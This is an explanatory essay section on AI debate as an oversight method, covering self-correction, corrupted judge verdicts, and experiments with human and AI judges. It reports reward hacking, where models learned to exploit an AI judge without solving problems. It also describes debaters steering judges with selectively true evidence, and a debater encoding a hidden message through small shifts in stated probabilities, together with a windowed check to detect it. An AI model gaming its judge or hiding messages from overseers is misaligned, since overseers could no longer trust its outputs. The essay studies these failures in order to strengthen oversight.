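For some functions, an overseer can remove systematic errors completely. Around 1990, Lipton and the team of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get reliable answers on every input. This is called self-correction, and it is possible only for certain classes of functions, according to the MIT course notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*.

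The usual example is a polynomial P of degree d over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Its values at any d + 1 other points determine its value at x. One can therefore find P(x) by picking a random number r, running the program on x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r, and combining the results.

The inputs are related, but each one alone is equally likely to be any element of the field. If the program is wrong on fewer than 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of these d + 1 inputs is below 1/3. Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking the majority result makes the chance of error as small as desired.

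As a small example, suppose a program should compute P(x) = x² + 1 modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The program is wrong on ten of the 101 inputs. One of them is x = 5, where it always returns 0 instead of 26. For any polynomial of degree 2,

P(x) = 3P(x + r) − 3P(x + 2r) + P(x + 3r)

With r = 7, the three inputs are 12, 19 and 26. If the program is right on all of them, it returns 44, 59 and 71, and the formula gives 132 − 177 + 71 = 26, the correct value at 5.

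Each of the three inputs in a round has about a 10% chance of being one of the ten bad ones, so a round fails at most 30% of the time. By the bound used for the jury theorem, about 80 rounds, or 240 runs of the program, bring the error below one in a thousand. Running the program 240 times on the input 5 instead would return 0 every time.

This satisfies the threshold condition for a component whose errors are purely systematic. It works on every input, even if an adversary chose where the program fails, as long as the adversary could not predict r. The method tolerates a program error rate of 11% for polynomials of degree 2, 3% for degree 10 and 0.3% for degree 100, though more elaborate methods tolerate higher rates. Self-correction also deals with debaters who steer towards the judge's errors, because the overseer's random numbers determine which inputs the program receives.

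A function can have this structure even if it is very hard to compute. The permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, belongs to one of the hardest classes of counting problems. But it is a polynomial, so self-correction works for 20 × 20 tables if the program that computes it is wrong on fewer than about 1.6% of them.

An overseer can also test for the structure without knowing any correct answers. *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* (Goldreich, 2016) describes a test that runs a program on d + 2 evenly spaced inputs and checks whether the results fit a polynomial of degree d. A program that computes such a polynomial always passes. For any other program, the chance of failing rises, up to a limit, with the share of its outputs that would have to change for it to compute such a polynomial. In the example, the program's results at 5, 12, 19 and 26 do not fit any polynomial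 of degree 2, so those four runs reveal an error.

If human judgement had the same structure, this would partly answer Wei Dai's first objection, because the overseer could estimate how inconsistent the judge was without an answer key. A program that computes the wrong polynomial at every input would still pass. But two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 101 inputs, so comparing one corrected answer with the truth at a random input would expose the wrong polynomial at least 98% of the time.

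### Does human judgement have such structure?

To correct a person's judgements in this way, an overseer would need to turn any question into several related ones whose correct answers determine the original answer. Each related question, taken alone, would also have to be a typical random question, so that a mistake about the original doesn't make mistakes about the others more likely.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. Suppose a judge consistently overrates essay A, and the overseer wants to know whether A is better than essay C. The overseer can check this indirectly using many different essays as B, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But every such check includes a comparison with A, so the judge's bias toward A affects them all.

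Some errors depend on details that the overseer can vary. If a judge reacts badly to certain names on job applications, the overseer can show each application under several random names and take the majority verdict. This removes the error if the judge treats most names fairly. Varying the names does not correct a mistaken view of which qualifications matter, because the qualifications are the same in every version.

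The one-question protocol by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem, because its random question is usually meaningless to people. Self-correction may therefore help remove biases that people already know about, but it is unlikely to correct a mistaken standard.

### Learning from corrupted verdicts

So far, the debaters have known how the judge would respond, but in training they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies this learning problem over many rounds. In each round, the debaters receive a question, predict the answer and hold a debate, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer.

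The debaters know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges. In the main results, they cooperate to learn the correct answers instead of competing. If every verdict is sound, the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistaken predictions, where d depends on the class of judges.

Lechner and colleagues then let an adversary corrupt k of the verdicts. They prove that, for every d, there is a class of judges for which any strategy makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes.

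Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive to wrong feedback. After each prediction, the learner is told the answer. If k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L measures how hard the task is and O hides a constant factor. As k grows, each wrong answer adds about one mistake, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong answers. When learning from debate, each corrupted verdict can add on the order of d mistakes, and the error rate can stay well above the corruption rate.

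The proof uses the same yes-or-no question in every round. There are 4d possible arguments, and each debate has room for two. If the correct answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", the judge says "yes" only after seeing one particular argument, and the debaters don't know which.

With d = 10, there are 40 arguments, so the debaters can try them all in 20 debates. If they alternate between predicting "yes" and "no", they make ten mistakes. Now suppose an adversary turns the judge's first five "yes" verdicts into "no". The debaters then have to try every argument six times to be sure of finding the right one. That can take 120 debates, and they make 60 mistakes if they keep alternating. Corrupting five verdicts, about 4% of the total, can therefore leave them wrong half the time for 120 debates.

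Another of their examples has a threshold. The same answer is correct in every round. Each question has four possible debates, and the judge gives the wrong verdict after one of them. If the debaters choose among the four at random, each verdict has a 75% chance of being right. Predicting the answer that most past verdicts favored then leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds there are.

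But suppose that in a random third of rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters say. Each verdict is then right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so it carries no information, and every strategy is wrong half the time on average. Below a corruption rate of one-third, the majority of past verdicts still converges on the correct answer. The equivalent limit for ordinary labels would be one-half. Debate's limit is lower because even its uncorrupted verdicts are right only ¾ of the time.

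Redundancy can limit the damage from corrupted verdicts. To handle k of them, Lechner and colleagues run 4k copies of the learning method, predict whatever most copies predict, and give each verdict to one copy chosen at random. The corrupted verdicts can then affect at most a quarter of the copies. The debaters make at most 16dk mistakes on average, which is within a constant factor of the lower bound.

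Competing debaters can do worse than cooperative ones. In one example, cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who each minimise their own avoidable losses can be wrong half the time. Real judges may be easier to learn from, since all of these examples use invented classes of judges and the lower bound lets an adversary choose which verdicts to corrupt. But if a judge has a blind spot that affects 1% of questions, k grows with the length of training, and a low error rate in the judge does not ensure a similarly low one in the model.

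### Judges who begin with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each judge had a general belief about the subject, for example about whether people have ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false.

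Next, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, and the judge chose again. The human judges had their own beliefs, which the experimenters measured at the start. The AI judges received a true or false belief in their instructions. About half of the judges in each group had the false belief.

| Judge | Accuracy of judges with a false belief, before and after debate | Accuracy of all judges, before and after debate |
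|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0%, 44.4% | 41.3%, 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1%, 8.1% | 52.3%, 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7%, 5.6% | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5%, 20.2% | 50.3%, 60.1% |

The overall improvement among the 92 human judges was statistically significant (p = 0.028). About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. When people instead questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one statement, accuracy changed from 51% to 49%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

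Only 45 people had a false belief, and their improvement was not significant on its own. After the debate they were still right less than 50% of the time, which is below the jury theorem's threshold. The experimenters grouped the human judges into threes and counted their votes. When most of a group had the false belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. Debate made these groups much more accurate, but adding more people like them would probably not have made the majority reliable.

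The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. When the judges had a false belief, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 less accurate but made Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o more accurate. Increasing panels from three AI judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

Discussion among the AI judges sometimes favoured the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and simulated personalities, minority judges gave up the correct answer 19% of the time and adopted it 26% of the time.

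The comparison between people and models is not quite fair. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 also probably knew many of the answers, since its accuracy was high without an assigned belief.

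Unlike these debaters, the models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, trained on rewards from an AI judge, using mathematics problems with known answers. A model trained alone learned to get high rewards without solving the problems correctly, and debate training reduced this. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues, cited in the research on false beliefs, debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can therefore make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit without removing them.

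### True statements that mislead

A judge can also form a false belief during a debate that ends with the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and there are many ways to show it. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose evidence that points to it. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion about the cause, which nobody has debated.

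Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the problem. Suppose an auditor has to show that a company's accounts contain a faulty invoice, and several suppliers have sent faulty ones. If the auditor always picks one from the same supplier, every finding is correct, but the findings together give a false impression of who is responsible.

Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob can challenge it. Bob has to tolerate small differences because both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples. Alice can therefore encode a hidden message by shifting all her estimates slightly, with little effect on her chance of winning.

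For the least sensitive computations, with K = 1, she can safely shift each step by up to about 0.04 percentage points. The information the debate reveals about her message is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With a shift of that size, it becomes substantial after on the order of six million steps. A long debate can therefore convey a message even though each step is accurate enough to pass.

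The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, because averaging reduces random errors and makes a constant shift easier to detect. For the shift above, a window of 256 steps is enough. An honest Alice with a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who keeps shifting her estimates wins less than 1% of the time. Detecting a shift half as large requires a window four times as long, and so more work for the judge.

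The analysis is mathematical, and it measures how much information a debate carries, not how much people's beliefs change. Holland and colleagues cite separate work by Hu and colleagues (2026) on language models that manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims. The proposed check also covers only persistent shifts in stated probabilities. In a debate in ordinary language, such as the one about the bridge, Bob would need some standard for a balanced selection of evidence, and the judge would have to apply it correctly.
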